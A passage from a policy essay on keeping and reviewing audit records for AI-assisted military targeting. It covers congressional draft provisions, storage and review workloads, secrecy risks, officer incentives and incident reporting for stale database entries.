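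Withheld items are the hardest to keep records of. A tool that scores 55 million phones can't usefully save a separate page for each one it rejects, but it can save the data and settings so that an investigator can run the ranking again. That may not work for language models, which can give different answers to the same question, so the agency would have to save their output.

The time an officer spends on a target also has to be interpreted carefully. An officer may leave a target open for 20 minutes while dealing with something else, or may reject an obvious error in five seconds. But if one officer approves 300 targets in a row at 20 seconds each, a supervisor can see a problem without knowing what the officer was thinking.

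The Senate draft's phrase "target selection data and logic" would cover the data and software, but it does not clearly cover what the screen showed or how long the user spent on the decision. The House draft requires traceability but doesn't list which records to keep. If the final law leaves these details out, the Pentagon could still add them to its policy or vendor contracts.

Storing the records would be easy. If each target's record took up 10 megabytes, a headquarters handling 1,000 targets a day would produce 10 gigabytes a day, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Reviewing them would be harder. At 30 minutes per record, checking all 1,000 would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour days, while checking a random 5% would take about three people. The headquarters could also review every case in which someone overrode a warning, since those are more likely to reveal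 faults.

Secrecy is a more serious objection to keeping a complete record. The record would hold sources, targets and software weaknesses in one place, which would make it very valuable to a hostile intelligence service. That risk is a good reason to restrict access and store the most sensitive details separately, but a weaker reason to keep no record, because the targeting system already holds most of the same information. Inspectors with security clearance could read individual cases, and the public could see aggregate figures, such as the share of reviewed entries that were out of date.

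Officers may also stop writing down doubts, or reject sound suggestions to protect themselves, if every hesitation could end up in a disciplinary file. Aviation authorities reduce this problem by separating safety investigations from decisions about punishment. Armed forces could do the same for most errors and still refer suspected crimes to prosecutors.

Delay matters most when troops are under fire or a target is about to move. Software can save the data, list and screen automatically, and reviewers can work after the strike, so only the steps the officer must take slow the decision. If staff had to write a reason for each of 1,000 approvals a day, at 15 seconds each, they would spend just over four hours on it in total. A force could drop that requirement in emergencies and keep it for planned strikes, where it could also block approval until someone had confirmed the age of the entry.

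Records also have to reach someone who must act on them. Section 1501 of the House draft would create a programme to report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and the Senate draft would set up a repository that includes near misses. Either could help with faults in the software, but a stale database entry might not count as an AI incident, since the software would have worked as designed. The database owner would need a separate duty to correct reported errors by a deadline, and the targeting software could flag the entry to every planner until it was corrected.
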